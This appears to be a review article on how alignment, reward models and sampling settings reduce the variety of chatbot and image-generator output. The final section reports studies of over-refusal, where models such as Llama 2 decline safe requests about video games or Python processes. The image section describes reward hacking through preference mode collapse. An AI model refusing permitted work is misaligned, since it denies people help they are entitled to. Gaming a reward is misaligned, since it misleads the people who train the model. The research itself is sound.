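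People might also compare time to a river in most of their answers. The comparison is at least as old as Heraclitus, and a model that repeats it could be reproducing human habits accurately. Jiang and colleagues' results show that chatbots repeat themselves and one another, but without human answers to the same queries, they don't show that chatbots do so more than people would.

Newer models still repeat themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that the average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805 across the twelve topics, in line with the original study.

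A later version of *Artificial Hivemind* is worded more cautiously. It now describes the time metaphors as forming "two visually prominent regions" in a two-dimensional plot of the data, although it still names the weaver as the second. A caption warns that answers to unrelated queries are not a matched baseline. The earlier version concluded that developers needed to solve the problem in training, while the later one presents changes to how people sample from a finished model as an important part of the solution, alongside training. The similarity figures that Schaeffer and colleagues quoted have not changed.

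Jiang and colleagues did not test base models, so their study cannot show whether alignment made different chatbots' answers alike. They suggest that developers may share data sources or may have trained their models on text that other chatbots wrote. If the second explanation is right, taking example answers from several teacher models, as Karouzos and colleagues advise, may add less variety than expected from the number of teachers.

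### Reward models and answers that divide people

Similar reward models, which score answers during training, could be another reason chatbots converge. Jiang and colleagues examined whether these models give equally good answers equal scores. They asked 25 people to rate each of 750 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people to choose between the answers in each of 500 pairs. They compared these 31,250 judgements with scores from six reward models and four language models used as judges, and with the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to the answers.

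The scores matched human ratings less well when answers were similar in quality or when raters disagreed about them. This matters because a small error in reward during preference training can lead a model to give the same answer almost every time.

Part of the drop in agreement, however, is a statistical effect of selecting similarly rated answers. Suppose a reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with human ratings across all answers. If a researcher keeps only answers whose ratings vary half as much, the correlation falls to about 0.35, even if the model's typical error stays the same. Selecting answers that divide people causes a related problem, because the average of 25 conflicting ratings is less precise. The smallest of these groups also held only 15 of the 750 answers. The results show that reward models are a poor guide to choosing among answers that people like about equally,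 but they are weaker evidence that the models make larger errors on divisive answers.

### Better stories that resemble one another

If chatbots return to the same ideas, people who use them may do so too, even as each person's work improves. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested this in an online experiment. Some participants received ideas from a language model before writing a short story, while others worked alone. Readers found the assisted writers' stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the gain was largest for less creative writers. But these stories were also more similar to one another than those written without help.

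Both results can be true because readers judge each story separately, whereas sameness is a property of the whole collection. Suppose a thousand writers working alone would spread evenly over 20 premises, but half of them ask a chatbot, which gives them all the same one of those premises. The chance that two randomly chosen stories share a premise rises from 5 percent to about 29 percent, and the effective number of premises falls from 20 to about 8. Every writer who took the suggestion may still have a better story. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves the group worse off.

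The comparison between writers with and without a model's help cannot show what alignment contributed, because a single shared book of story ideas might also have made the stories more alike. Attributing the loss of variety to alignment requires a third group of writers, helped by a model without post-training.

### Writing with a base model and with a tuned one

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers to write argumentative essays of about 300 words on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer completed three essays on different topics, in random order: one alone, one with GPT-3 (OpenAI's base model davinci), and one with InstructGPT (text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback). The experiment produced 100 essays of each kind.

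When a writer pressed the Tab key, the software offered five continuations from the model. Writers had to request suggestions at least five times per essay but could reject them all. They used the two models almost equally, requesting suggestions about nine times per essay and accepting about 70 percent of the time. In essays written with GPT-3, the model supplied 36 percent of the characters, compared with 32 percent for InstructGPT. A difference in variety is therefore unlikely to come from writers relying more on one model than the other.

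To compare arguments as well as wording, Padmakumar and He had another language model summarize each essay as a list of key points, about seven on average. They measured how much the wording of these lists overlapped between essays on the same topic, then grouped similar points and counted how many distinct ones remained.

| Measure | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between essays' key points (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
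| Distinct key points | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Distinct five-word sequences | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

The shares of distinct key points depend on how similar two points must be to count as the same. The table uses one of four thresholds the researchers tried, and InstructGPT had the lowest share at all four. At the table's threshold, the hundred InstructGPT essays contained about 45 fewer distinct points than the hundred essays people wrote alone, out of nearly 700 key points in each group.

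The essays written with GPT-3, the base model, did not differ significantly from those written alone, but they were slightly less varied on every measure in the table, and a larger experiment might detect a small loss. Comparing the two models directly gives stronger evidence. Essays written with InstructGPT overlapped significantly more than those written with GPT-3 and made significantly fewer distinct points. The overlap result is probably less certain than the test suggests, because the test treats the essays' scores as independent even though each score depends on the other essays on the same topic.

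InstructGPT's suggestions were more alike than GPT-3's, with an average overlap of 0.20 among the five continuations offered at a time, compared with 0.11. Key points from InstructGPT's text were also more similar across essays than those from GPT-3's. The points that writers contributed themselves were about equally varied with either model, and their own phrasing was no more repetitive than when they worked alone. Most of the loss of variety therefore came from the text that writers accepted.

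That result is fairly reassuring, but it may not apply to other uses. Writers in Doshi and Hauser's study received story ideas, and their stories still became more alike, so a narrow model can influence a text without supplying its sentences. Padmakumar and He observed only single sessions, and habits might change over months of use.

Their experiment is the best evidence that tuning a model affects the variety of what people write with it. However, it used two models that OpenAI already offered, not a matched pair trained from one base, so the models may have differed in ways other than tuning. Both are also several years old and worked by continuing the writer's text. Most people now ask a chatbot for ideas or a whole draft, which could increase the loss of variety, though a chatbot can also give ten different arguments on request, which could reduce it.

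### The average effect across experiments

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies of people creating with AI. Several results often came from the same study, so they used a three-level analysis, which separates the random error in each result from differences between results within a study and differences between studies. This prevents a study with many measurements from counting as many independent experiments.

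The conference version, *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), reports a small but statistically significant loss of variety (d = 0.334). The average similarity with AI was about a third of a standard deviation higher than without it. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen similarity score from the AI group would be higher than one from the other group about 59 percent of the time. Because this is close to an even split, a teacher or editor who compared a few texts would probably not notice the difference.

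According to PsyPost's *Real world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output*, the analysis also found the small loss outside the laboratory, in quasi-experiments, which compare groups that researchers did not assign at random. Such groups may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence that AI causes the loss, but it makes it less likely that the loss occurs only in artificial tasks. De Rooij and Biskjaer compare the loss to fixation, a long-known effect in which seeing examples limits the ideas people have afterwards. They argue that AI makes the effect larger because so many people see similar examples at the same time.

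This explanation doesn't require alignment, because any popular source of examples could cause fixation, including a base model if enough people saw the same outputs. The 0.334 figure measures the effect of using AI, so we can't tell from it how much smaller the loss would be with a more varied model.

### Chatbots compared with web search

Sameness in chatbots' answers to factual questions affects which facts people come across. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared 27 language models with an ordinary web search on 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, K-pop and the Falklands War. They wrote 200 differently worded requests per topic, and every model answered each request twice, once from memory and once with passages from web pages supplied in the prompt (retrieval-augmented generation). Another language model split the 1.7 million answers into about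 70 million claims, and a classifier grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

The result is an effective number of claims for each topic. Comparing equal numbers of claims would favour the less varied sources, because a small sample already contains most of their claims. Wright and colleagues therefore reduced the samples until all were about equally complete. The web pages, which were the top 40 Google results, were often less complete than the models' samples even before this step, so the comparison probably understates how varied the web pages are.

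| Source | Effective number of claims per topic |
|---|---|
| Average model, from memory | about 940 |
| Average model, with retrieved passages | about 1,600 |
| GPT-5, the most varied system | 2,621 |
| Web search | 3,110 |

Search results were 18.7 percent more varied than GPT-5's answers and more than three times as varied as those of the average model answering from memory. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) says that GPT-5 provides at least 18.7 percent less varied information than search, but the same figures give a shortfall of 15.7 percent. Both percentages describe what many people would collectively learn if they phrased their questions in different ways. One person who asks a single question and reads one answer may see more or fewer claims than someone who opens only the first search result.

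Variety increased between late 2022 and 2025 in all the model families except Qwen, with the largest jumps at Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Schaeffer and colleagues found that newer models were no less repetitive than older ones, but the two studies measured different things. A model can learn to mention more facts about the Berlin Wall and still compare time to a river whenever it is asked for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated one request many times, while Wright and colleagues varied the wording 200 ways.

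The count includes false claims as well as true ones, so a model that invents a different date each time would score as more varied than one that always gives the right date. This could affect the surprising finding that smaller models were more varied than larger ones, with a gap of roughly 400 claims per topic between the smallest and largest groups. Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize more and therefore repeat the same material, but smaller models might also make more mistakes. Deciding between these explanations would require checking whether the additional claims are true.

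Every model in the comparison had been instruction-tuned, so the results cannot establish that alignment caused the gap between chatbots and search. A base model answering the same requests might be closer to search or further from it. The results show that post-training does not hold variety at one level, because later tuned models produced more varied claims than earlier ones, and the same models produced more varied claims when they had web pages to draw on.

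The benefit of retrieved passages was larger for topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for most others, probably because Wright and colleagues ran their searches from the United States. They also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia in English and in local languages. For five of eight countries, the answers reflected the English articles significantly more than the local ones, and the reverse was true for none. The requests were in English, so the result does not show what a user would learn by asking in Hindi or Portuguese.

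## Guidance strength and preference rewards in image generators

Preference training makes the output of image generators less varied, much as it does with chatbots. Guidance, the sampling control that makes a picture match its prompt more closely, reduces variety further, though anyone who runs the model directly can usually turn it down.

### Diffusion and classifier-free guidance

The generators in this section are diffusion models or closely related models, which start from random noise and remove it over several dozen steps. To train one, developers add a random amount of noise to a captioned picture and have a network predict that noise. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so a new seed gives a new picture for the same prompt.

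Diffusion models have no simple equivalent of a lower temperature. When researchers tried reducing the random noise during generation, they got blurry pictures. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a substitute that also trades variety for quality. At each step, their method runs the network once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, then extrapolates along the difference:

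ε̃ = ε(z, c) + w · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

Here z is the noisy picture, c is the prompt, ε(z, c) is the noise predicted with the prompt, and ε(z) is the noise predicted without it. A w of 0 gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and higher values push the prediction further in the direction the prompt changed it. One network can make both predictions because the developers blank the prompt for a random share of the training pictures. In Ho and Salimans's tests, blanking 10 or 20 percent worked about equally well, and blanking 50 percent worked worse.

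Much software uses a different scale, s, equal to 1 + w. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives the formula in that form, where an s of 1 means no guidance. The default s of 7.5 in Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) therefore corresponds to a w of 6.5. According to *Generative Models* (2026), DALL·E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all adopted the method.

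Extrapolation favours pictures that are typical of the prompt. By Bayes' rule, comparing how likely a picture is with and without the prompt amounts to asking how likely the picture would be to carry that prompt as its caption. Guidance therefore aims roughly at a distribution proportional to

p(x | c) · p(c | x)^w

where p(x | c) is the model's ordinary probability of picture x for prompt c, and p(c | x) is the chance that x would have the caption c. Suppose a model draws three kinds of picture for the prompt "a castle".

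| Kind of picture | Chance of the caption "a castle" | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle on a distant hill | 0.2 | 50% | 24% | 2% | 0.02% |
| Castle filling the frame | 0.8 | 30% | 57% | 90% | 99% |
| Hall inside a castle | 0.4 | 20% | 19% | 8% | 0.7% |
| Effective number | | 2.80 | 2.66 | 1.46 | 1.05 |

A lower temperature would favour pictures of a distant castle, since they are the most common kind without guidance. Guidance nearly eliminates them because they could just as well be captioned as pictures of hills.

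Real guidance follows this formula only approximately. Ho and Salimans point out that both predictions come from an unconstrained neural network, so their difference is generally not the gradient of any classifier. Even perfect predictions would not give exactly this distribution, because guidance sharpens the distribution of noisy pictures separately at every noise level, which differs from sharpening the distribution of clean pictures and then adding noise. High guidance also changes how pictures look within each kind. At a w of 3, Ho and Salimans got saturated colours, which a shift from one kind of castle to another would not explain.

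### The trade-off Ho and Salimans measured

Ho and Salimans tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, using class labels such as "malamute" in place of text prompts. They generated 50,000 pictures at each setting and computed two scores. FID measures the distance from real pictures. The Inception score is high when an image-recognition network can confidently identify what each picture shows and the pictures cover many classes. These are their results for 128-by-128-pixel pictures made in 256 steps.

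| w | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improves both FID and the Inception score. Beyond a guidance strength (w) of about 0.3, pictures become easier to recognize, but the set moves away from real photographs. FID is nearly the same at w = 0 and w = 1, probably for different reasons, since both poor pictures and missing kinds of picture make it worse. The rising Inception score is weak evidence that people would like the pictures more, because guidance favours recognizable pictures by design. The sample pictures also show a loss of variety, with malamutes looking much more alike under strong guidance.

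The best FID came at a guidance strength far below SDXL's default of 6.5. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because a written prompt constrains a picture more than a class label does and users want images that match their prompts. Still, a default that high reduces variety considerably in exchange for a closer match to the prompt.

### Changing when and how guidance acts

Much of this loss may be avoidable, because some denoising steps affect variety more than others. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated groups of pictures that shared their first denoising steps and then finished separately. The more steps the pictures shared, the more alike they were, and the first third of the steps accounted for about 66 percent of the change. Early steps settle the composition, and later ones mostly add detail.

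One remedy is to switch guidance off during the noisiest steps and apply it only after the composition has formed. The prompt still influences the early steps through the ordinary prediction. Skipping guidance also saves computation, because an unguided step needs only one run of the network. However, images may match the prompt less well when it specifies a composition, such as a dog to the left of a cat.

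Another remedy replaces the unprompted prediction with one from a weaker version of the model, smaller or less trained, given the same prompt. Since both predictions use the prompt, their difference mainly reflects the weaker model's mistakes. Extrapolating away from those mistakes can improve quality without favouring the pictures most typical of the prompt. The method works only if the weaker model makes the same kinds of mistakes as the full one, and it requires training or keeping a second model.

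A developer can also add random noise to the vectors that encode the prompt and reduce that noise to zero as the picture forms. Each picture then starts from a slightly different version of the prompt, even with strong guidance. Too much noise makes the generator ignore part of the prompt.

### How reward models score pictures

Preference training needs a score for each picture. HPS-v2.1, a widely used reward model, computes this score with a fine-tuned version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns a picture and a text into vectors, and the cosine similarity between them measures how well they match. Fine-tuning on people's choices between generated pictures makes this similarity reflect visual appeal as well. HPS-v2.1 scores each picture separately, so the score does not depend on whether the generator has just made fifty others like it.

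Developers can also train directly on people's choices with Diffusion-DPO. The probability of a picture is hard to compute, so the method uses denoising error as a stand-in. It adds noise to the preferred and rejected pictures and measures how well the tuned and reference models predict that noise. The loss falls when the tuned model improves on the reference more for the preferred picture than for the rejected one. Diffusion-DPO targets roughly the same KL-penalized optimum as DPO for text, so slight preferences can again become large differences in frequency.

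Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores for new pictures it generates during training. Much recent work uses flow models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, which learn a path from noise to picture. Normally the seed fully determines the result, so a method called Flow-GRPO adds randomness at every step. This makes it possible to train these models with GRPO, which scores each output against a group made for the same prompt.

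Liu and colleagues describe how this narrows the output. They divide the possible pictures for a prompt into kinds. If q_k is the share of pictures of kind k, r_k their average reward, and r̄ the average reward of all pictures, the share changes at the rate

q_k · (r_k − r̄)

Under this equation, which leaves out the KL penalty, a kind of image with even a slightly higher average reward than the others grows until it makes up nearly all the output. A kind can therefore disappear just because the model draws it badly. Frontal portraits would replace profile ones if the model drew more of the profiles badly, even if people liked good examples of both equally.

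### Preference mode collapse

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "preference mode collapse" for a generator's convergence on a narrow range of high-scoring images. The paper treats this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what people want. In one example, the generator produced an oily, over-rendered image for a minimalist prompt, and the reward model scored it high even though a person rated it low. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the reward model's score, which suggests that changing the prompt suitably could offset the reward model's bias toward glossy images.

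The paper measures the collapse with its own benchmark, DivGenBench, whose 3,200 prompts are divided equally among faces, art style, layout and tone. The face prompts specify age, ethnicity, sex and facial features, and the score is the average similarity between the generated faces. The style prompts each name one of 27 art styles, and the score estimates how much of a reference collection of paintings the generated images cover. For layout, the benchmark compares where objects appear in several pictures made from the same prompt. For tone, it measures the spread of saturation, brightness and contrast across pictures whose prompts request different lighting or colour.

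Most of these prompts therefore test whether a generator can vary its output on request, which is close to the steerability that Dierking and colleagues studied in text models. A generator could do well on these prompts and still produce nearly the same picture every time it is given a vague one.

Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, with three existing methods and their own, D²-Align. All the tuned models in the table used HPS-v2.1 as the reward.

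| Model | Training steps | HPS-v2.1 score | Similarity of faces (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tone variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untuned | | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 300 | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 300 | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 20 | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
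| D²-Align | 20 | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO earned the highest reward but lost three quarters of the style coverage. Its score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, also fell from 0.66 to 0.52. Adding plain CLIP similarity to the reward preserved much more variety, with a style coverage of 0.133 and faces about as varied as the untuned model's.

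People noticed the collapse too. Twenty evaluators looked at sets of pictures from all five models and chose the model whose pictures best reflected the requested variety. For tone, they chose untuned FLUX 26.7 percent of the time and Flow-GRPO 7.7 percent. For style, the figures were 18.2 and 8.6 percent.

### Directional Decoupling Alignment

D²-Align, short for Directional Decoupling Alignment, corrects the reward by changing the text vector that the reward model compares with each picture. In the first stage, the generator stays fixed while training adjusts a correction vector b. The method adds b to the prompt's vector e and also subtracts it, rescales both results to length one, and extrapolates from one to the other:

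ẽ = e₋ + 1.5 · (e₊ − e₋)

The first stage optimizes b so that the generator's existing pictures score as highly as possible against ẽ. The second stage keeps b fixed and trains the generator on the corrected reward.

It is not obvious why this should protect variety, since the first stage uses no human ratings and no measure of variety. It may be that b moves the text vector towards the look of the untuned generator's pictures, so the generator gains less by abandoning that look in the second stage. The correction would then keep the generator close to the original model, somewhat as a KL penalty does.

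D²-Align has the best variety scores in the table, slightly better than those of untuned FLUX. In a separate test of quality, evaluators chose its picture as the best of five 48.2 percent of the time. But its generator trained for only 20 steps, while the two methods that collapsed trained for 300. SRPO also trained for 20 steps and kept most of its variety without this correction. The step counts are only a rough guide, because the amount of change per step differs between methods. Still, the table doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the correction and how much from stopping early. In a better test, Chen and colleagues added the vector to DanceGRPO without changing its other settings, and they report that this also reduced the collapse.

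### Rewarding unusual pictures

Liu and colleagues instead reward variety within each group of pictures. They sort the group into clusters with DreamSim, a network that estimates how similar two pictures look to people, and give each picture a bonus of √(N/n), where N is the size of the group and n is the size of the picture's cluster. In a group of 16 with 12 frontal portraits and 4 profiles, each frontal portrait gets a bonus of about 1.15 and each profile gets 2. The training reward is the quality score plus 0.7 times the bonus.

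They also replace the KL penalty. In Flow-GRPO, the penalty at each step is the squared difference between the two models' predictions divided by the variance of the added noise. The variance is largest in the early steps, so the penalty is weakest when the composition forms. Their replacement is the squared difference alone, applied only to the first four steps.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the average DreamSim distance between images rose from 0.128 with Flow-GRPO to 0.152 with the new method, an increase of almost 19 percent. With another reward model, and with FLUX, it rose by about 14 percent. Quality scores stayed level or improved slightly.

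The comparison somewhat favors the new method. The headline result measures variety with DreamSim, the same network used for the training reward, although other measures moved in the same direction. The researchers also left the KL penalty out of the Flow-GRPO baseline because it slowed the improvement in quality, so the gain is measured against a version of Flow-GRPO that is especially prone to collapse.

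### Variety lost while learning to follow prompts

A reward can reduce variety even if it doesn't measure taste. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) examined a public version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that Flow-GRPO's developers had trained on GenEval's checks. An object detector supplied the reward, so a plain picture could score as high as a beautiful one.

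Training raised the share of fully correct pictures from 51 to 91 percent on 553 prompts the model had not been trained on, but the average distance between eight pictures of the same prompt fell by a third, from 0.36 to 0.24. The models before and after training used the same moderate guidance, so this loss of variety is in addition to any that guidance had already caused. Part of the loss came from having fewer mistakes, which tend to be varied. The largest fall, from 0.39 to 0.22, was on prompts about spatial relations, such as "a cup left of an umbrella", where the tuned model had converged on one stock layout.

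Zhang and Liu attribute the narrowing to how a flow model uses noise. Training cannot change how much random noise goes in, but it can change which picture each seed leads to. When one seed leads to a rewarded picture, training bends the paths from nearby seeds towards that picture too. More seeds then lead to rewarded pictures, and the pictures they would otherwise have produced disappear.

The developers had also released a version trained without the KL penalty. It was about as accurate overall as the version trained with it, but every picture had the same pale background, and different seeds gave nearly identical compositions. It also failed almost every time on some prompts. The original model drew "a white sandwich" correctly in 28 percent of its pictures, compared with 84 percent for the model trained with the penalty and 3 percent for the one trained without it. The penalty also preserved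 some of the original model's mistakes. The original model drew a toy when prompted for a purple bear, and the detector did not count the toy as a bear. The model trained with the penalty still drew toys, while the one trained without it drew an animal.

Without any training, generating eight pictures with the original model and letting the detector choose the best recovered 90 percent of the gain in accuracy for single objects, pairs of objects, counting, colours and matching colours to objects, but only 41 percent for spatial relations. Choosing among pictures takes eight times as much computation, but it doesn't narrow the range of pictures the model can produce. Zhang and Liu studied one base model and one training method, and they measured success with the same detector that supplied the reward, so people might rate the improvement differently.

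### Distillation into few-step generators

Generators that need dozens of steps are slow, so developers use distillation to train a student model to do in one or a few steps what its teacher does in many. A perfect student would produce the same picture as its teacher from every seed and lose no variety. In practice, developers often train the student on guided output, which builds the guidance into its weights, and users may be unable to turn it down. Some methods also train the student against a second network that tries to recognize the student's pictures, as in a GAN, which brings back the risk that the model will stop producing whole kinds of picture.

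There are fewer direct measurements of distillation's effect on variety than of guidance's. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Astolfi and others in which a fast "Turbo" model produced more realistic pictures that matched their prompts better, while older latent diffusion models produced more varied ones. The models probably differed in more than the number of steps, so distillation may explain only part of the difference.

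### Captioning and redrawing the same picture

Small losses of variety can accumulate when one model's output becomes another's input. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) used SDXL to generate an image from a prompt and LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, to describe it in at most 50 words, then used the description as the next prompt. They started from 100 prompts chosen to be as different as possible and ran each at seven captioning temperatures, for a total of 700 runs of 100 cycles each.

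In one run, a picture of a politician with a newspaper turned into people reading in a library and then into a luxurious red room. Other runs ended in stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals or city streets at night. The researchers called the results "visual elevator music". They grouped the 700 final captions into 12 motifs, which appeared at every temperature. The count depends on the clustering method, which would find groups even in widely scattered captions. The final pictures are better evidence, because the repetition is easy to see.

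The experiment does not show that alignment caused the convergence. Hintze and colleagues also tried every pairing of four image generators with four captioning models, and the runs still ended in clusters of similar pictures. One of the generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5, dates from 2022, before the reinforcement learning methods described above. The choice of captioning model explained 13.6 percent of the variation in how much the captions changed from one cycle to the next, while the image generator explained 0.2 percent, which is indistinguishable from chance. These figures describe the speed of the drift but do little to explain why it ends in pictures of lighthouses.

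Several features of the loop could narrow the output without any preference training. The 50-word limit discards most of a picture's details, and the generator fills them in with likely ones in the next drawing. The instruction to use "vivid, artistic terms" may favour dramatic scenery. SDXL also ran at its default guidance of 7.5, so every cycle pushed the picture towards what was typical of its caption. Hintze, quoted in Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*, attributes the convergence largely to the training data, which reflect what people tend to photograph.

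The small effect of the starting prompts is also unsurprising, because each cycle depends only on the latest caption, and the influence of the starting point tends to fade in a random process of that kind. In runs of up to 1,000 cycles, the pictures sometimes kept one motif for several hundred cycles and then switched to another. The small number of motifs is more interesting. Measuring how much alignment contributes to it would require running the same loop with one generator before and after preference training, with the captioning model, word limit and guidance unchanged.

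## Whether safety tuning itself causes mode collapse

The suspicion that safety tuning makes a chatbot's stories bland can mean three things. Training on safety examples might narrow even harmless creative work. Preference training might narrow a model's output whatever the examples are about, in which case safety examples play no special part. Or safety tuning might remove only particular themes and voices, such as persuasive liars. A developer could tell these claims apart by training one model twice, with and without safety examples, and comparing how the two versions write poems about autumn and monologues for a fictional blackmailer.

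| Claim | Poems about autumn | Blackmailer's monologues |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples narrow harmless work | Less varied with safety examples | Less varied with safety examples |
| Preference training narrows everything | Narrow either way | Narrow either way |
| Safety tuning removes certain themes and voices | No difference | Less varied, or missing, with safety examples |

More than one of these claims can be true. There is good evidence that training on rewards narrows output even without safety examples, as it did with summaries and with an image generator rewarded only for drawing the right objects. Typicality bias would also affect every subject. The losses that Karouzos and colleagues measured on arithmetic and news summaries are harder to interpret. Those tasks have no safety content, but the Olmo 3 training mixture did, and the effects of that content could have spread. It is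 still uncertain whether safety examples add to the narrowing.

### Mohammadi's experiments with Llama 2

Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, argued that training meant to reduce bias and toxicity had made Meta's Llama 2 less creative. He compared the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions at a temperature of 1.

In Mohammadi's first experiment, each model invented 100 customers, one at a time, and wrote each customer's review of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch. In the second, each model continued the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. In the third, each model wrote 100 continuations of a sentence about the head of a startup, and he computed the entropy of the five most likely tokens at every step.

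| Measure | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Myers–Briggs personality types, out of 16 | 16 | 6 |
| Customers' ages | Under 10 to nearly 70 | 28 to 35 |
| Customers' gender | About 80% male | Nearly all female |
| Tone of reviews, from −1 to 1 | −0.75 to 0.97 | Almost all near 1 |
| Average similarity of the Grace Hopper passages | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Average entropy of the next token | 1.48 bits | 0.96 bits |

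The entropies correspond to about 2.8 and 1.9 equally likely tokens, out of a possible 5. The similarity score is based on the words two passages share, so it measures wording more than meaning. The chat model's passages about Hopper fell into four clusters. When Mohammadi cut one passage short and made the model continue from "She was not", it chose a few unlikely words and then returned to one of its usual descriptions.

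This narrowing went beyond harmful content, since no safety policy forbids customers over the age of 35. It could still have come from either the safety examples or the rest of the training. The chat model was trained with both SFT and RLHF, and Meta's reward combined the scores of two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Helpfulness raters could easily have preferred cheerful reviews. The chat model had also learned to answer as an assistant, and its reviews were about four times as long as the base model's. Mohammadi used the chat template only in the first experiment, so the template cannot explain the other two results, but the habits the model learned with it might.

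Some of the base model's variety is also of doubtful value, such as its coffee machine reviewers under the age of 10. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) extended the comparison of base and tuned models to GPT and OLMo, scoring text by how little of it matches existing text on the web. The score fell by 30.1 percent after RLHF when the researchers counted only exact matches, but by 8.9 percent when they also counted matches in meaning. This comparison has the same weakness, because everything else in post-training changed along with the safety examples.

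### How refusal training spreads to harmless requests

To teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, developers collect examples of them, pair each with a refusal, and add the pairs to the SFT data. In preference training, they then reward refusing such requests over complying.

The resulting refusals are an extreme case of mode collapse. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful instructions begin with "I cannot provide information". Refusals depend very little on the prompt beyond a rough signal that it is harmful. The study suggests that the uniformity comes from the training answers, because models trained on refusals written for each prompt did not converge on one fixed text. A stock refusal is a problem only when the model extends it to harmless requests.

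*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains how safety training can lead a model to refuse harmless prompts, a problem called over-refusal. Training on one prompt also changes the model's answers to other prompts, especially those it processes similarly. Training it to refuse "How do I kill my neighbour?" therefore also makes it somewhat more likely to refuse "How do I kill a Python process?" When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, this influence was particularly strong between toxic prompts and prompts that only looked toxic, and it remained so throughout safety training. Over-refusal appeared early.

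Harmless wording can also become a cue for refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) took harmful training prompts and removed only the explicitly harmful words. A prompt asking for step-by-step instructions for breaking into a house, for instance, would be reduced to the request for step-by-step instructions. In the model's internal representations, the harmless questions it refused were closer to these leftovers than the harmless questions it answered were.

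The form of the training answers also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divided safety answers into the refusal statement and the explanation that follows, and found that the statement contributes substantially to false refusals. Even formulaic openings that did not refuse anything could make a model more sensitive to superficial cues. A model can apparently learn to respond to certain wording with a stock opening without learning why the request was dangerous.

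This mechanism makes it plausible that safety examples affect harmless creative work, but the studies measured whether models refused, not whether the stories they did write became more alike. A model could refuse one thriller in ten and still write the other nine with as much variety as before.

### Over-refusal from XSTest to current models

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early test of over-refusal. It contains 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, such as how to kill weeds or where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Röttger and colleagues labelled every answer by hand. A partial refusal both declines and answers, for example by warning against killing time at an airport and then suggesting ways to pass it.

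| Model | Safe prompts fully refused | Partially refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, with a guardrail prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation. Removing Llama 2's system prompt, without changing the model's weights, cut its full refusals by almost two thirds, so much of its excessive caution came from those instructions.

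The models handled questions about fiction and games worst. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions about violent or illegal acts in safe settings, including one about killing someone in the video game Call of Duty. It usually identified the setting as safe but refused anyway. Mistral's guarded model refused to help a film director blow up a fake hospital. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to lexical overfitting, in which models react too strongly to particular words.

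Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave thousands of prompts from over-refusal tests to six production models in August 2026. The older tests were close to saturated, as the models refused few of their prompts. On the more difficult OR-Bench-Hard, Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2 percent of the prompts itself, and a separate classifier blocked another 17.4 percent, nearly three quarters of all those that went unanswered.

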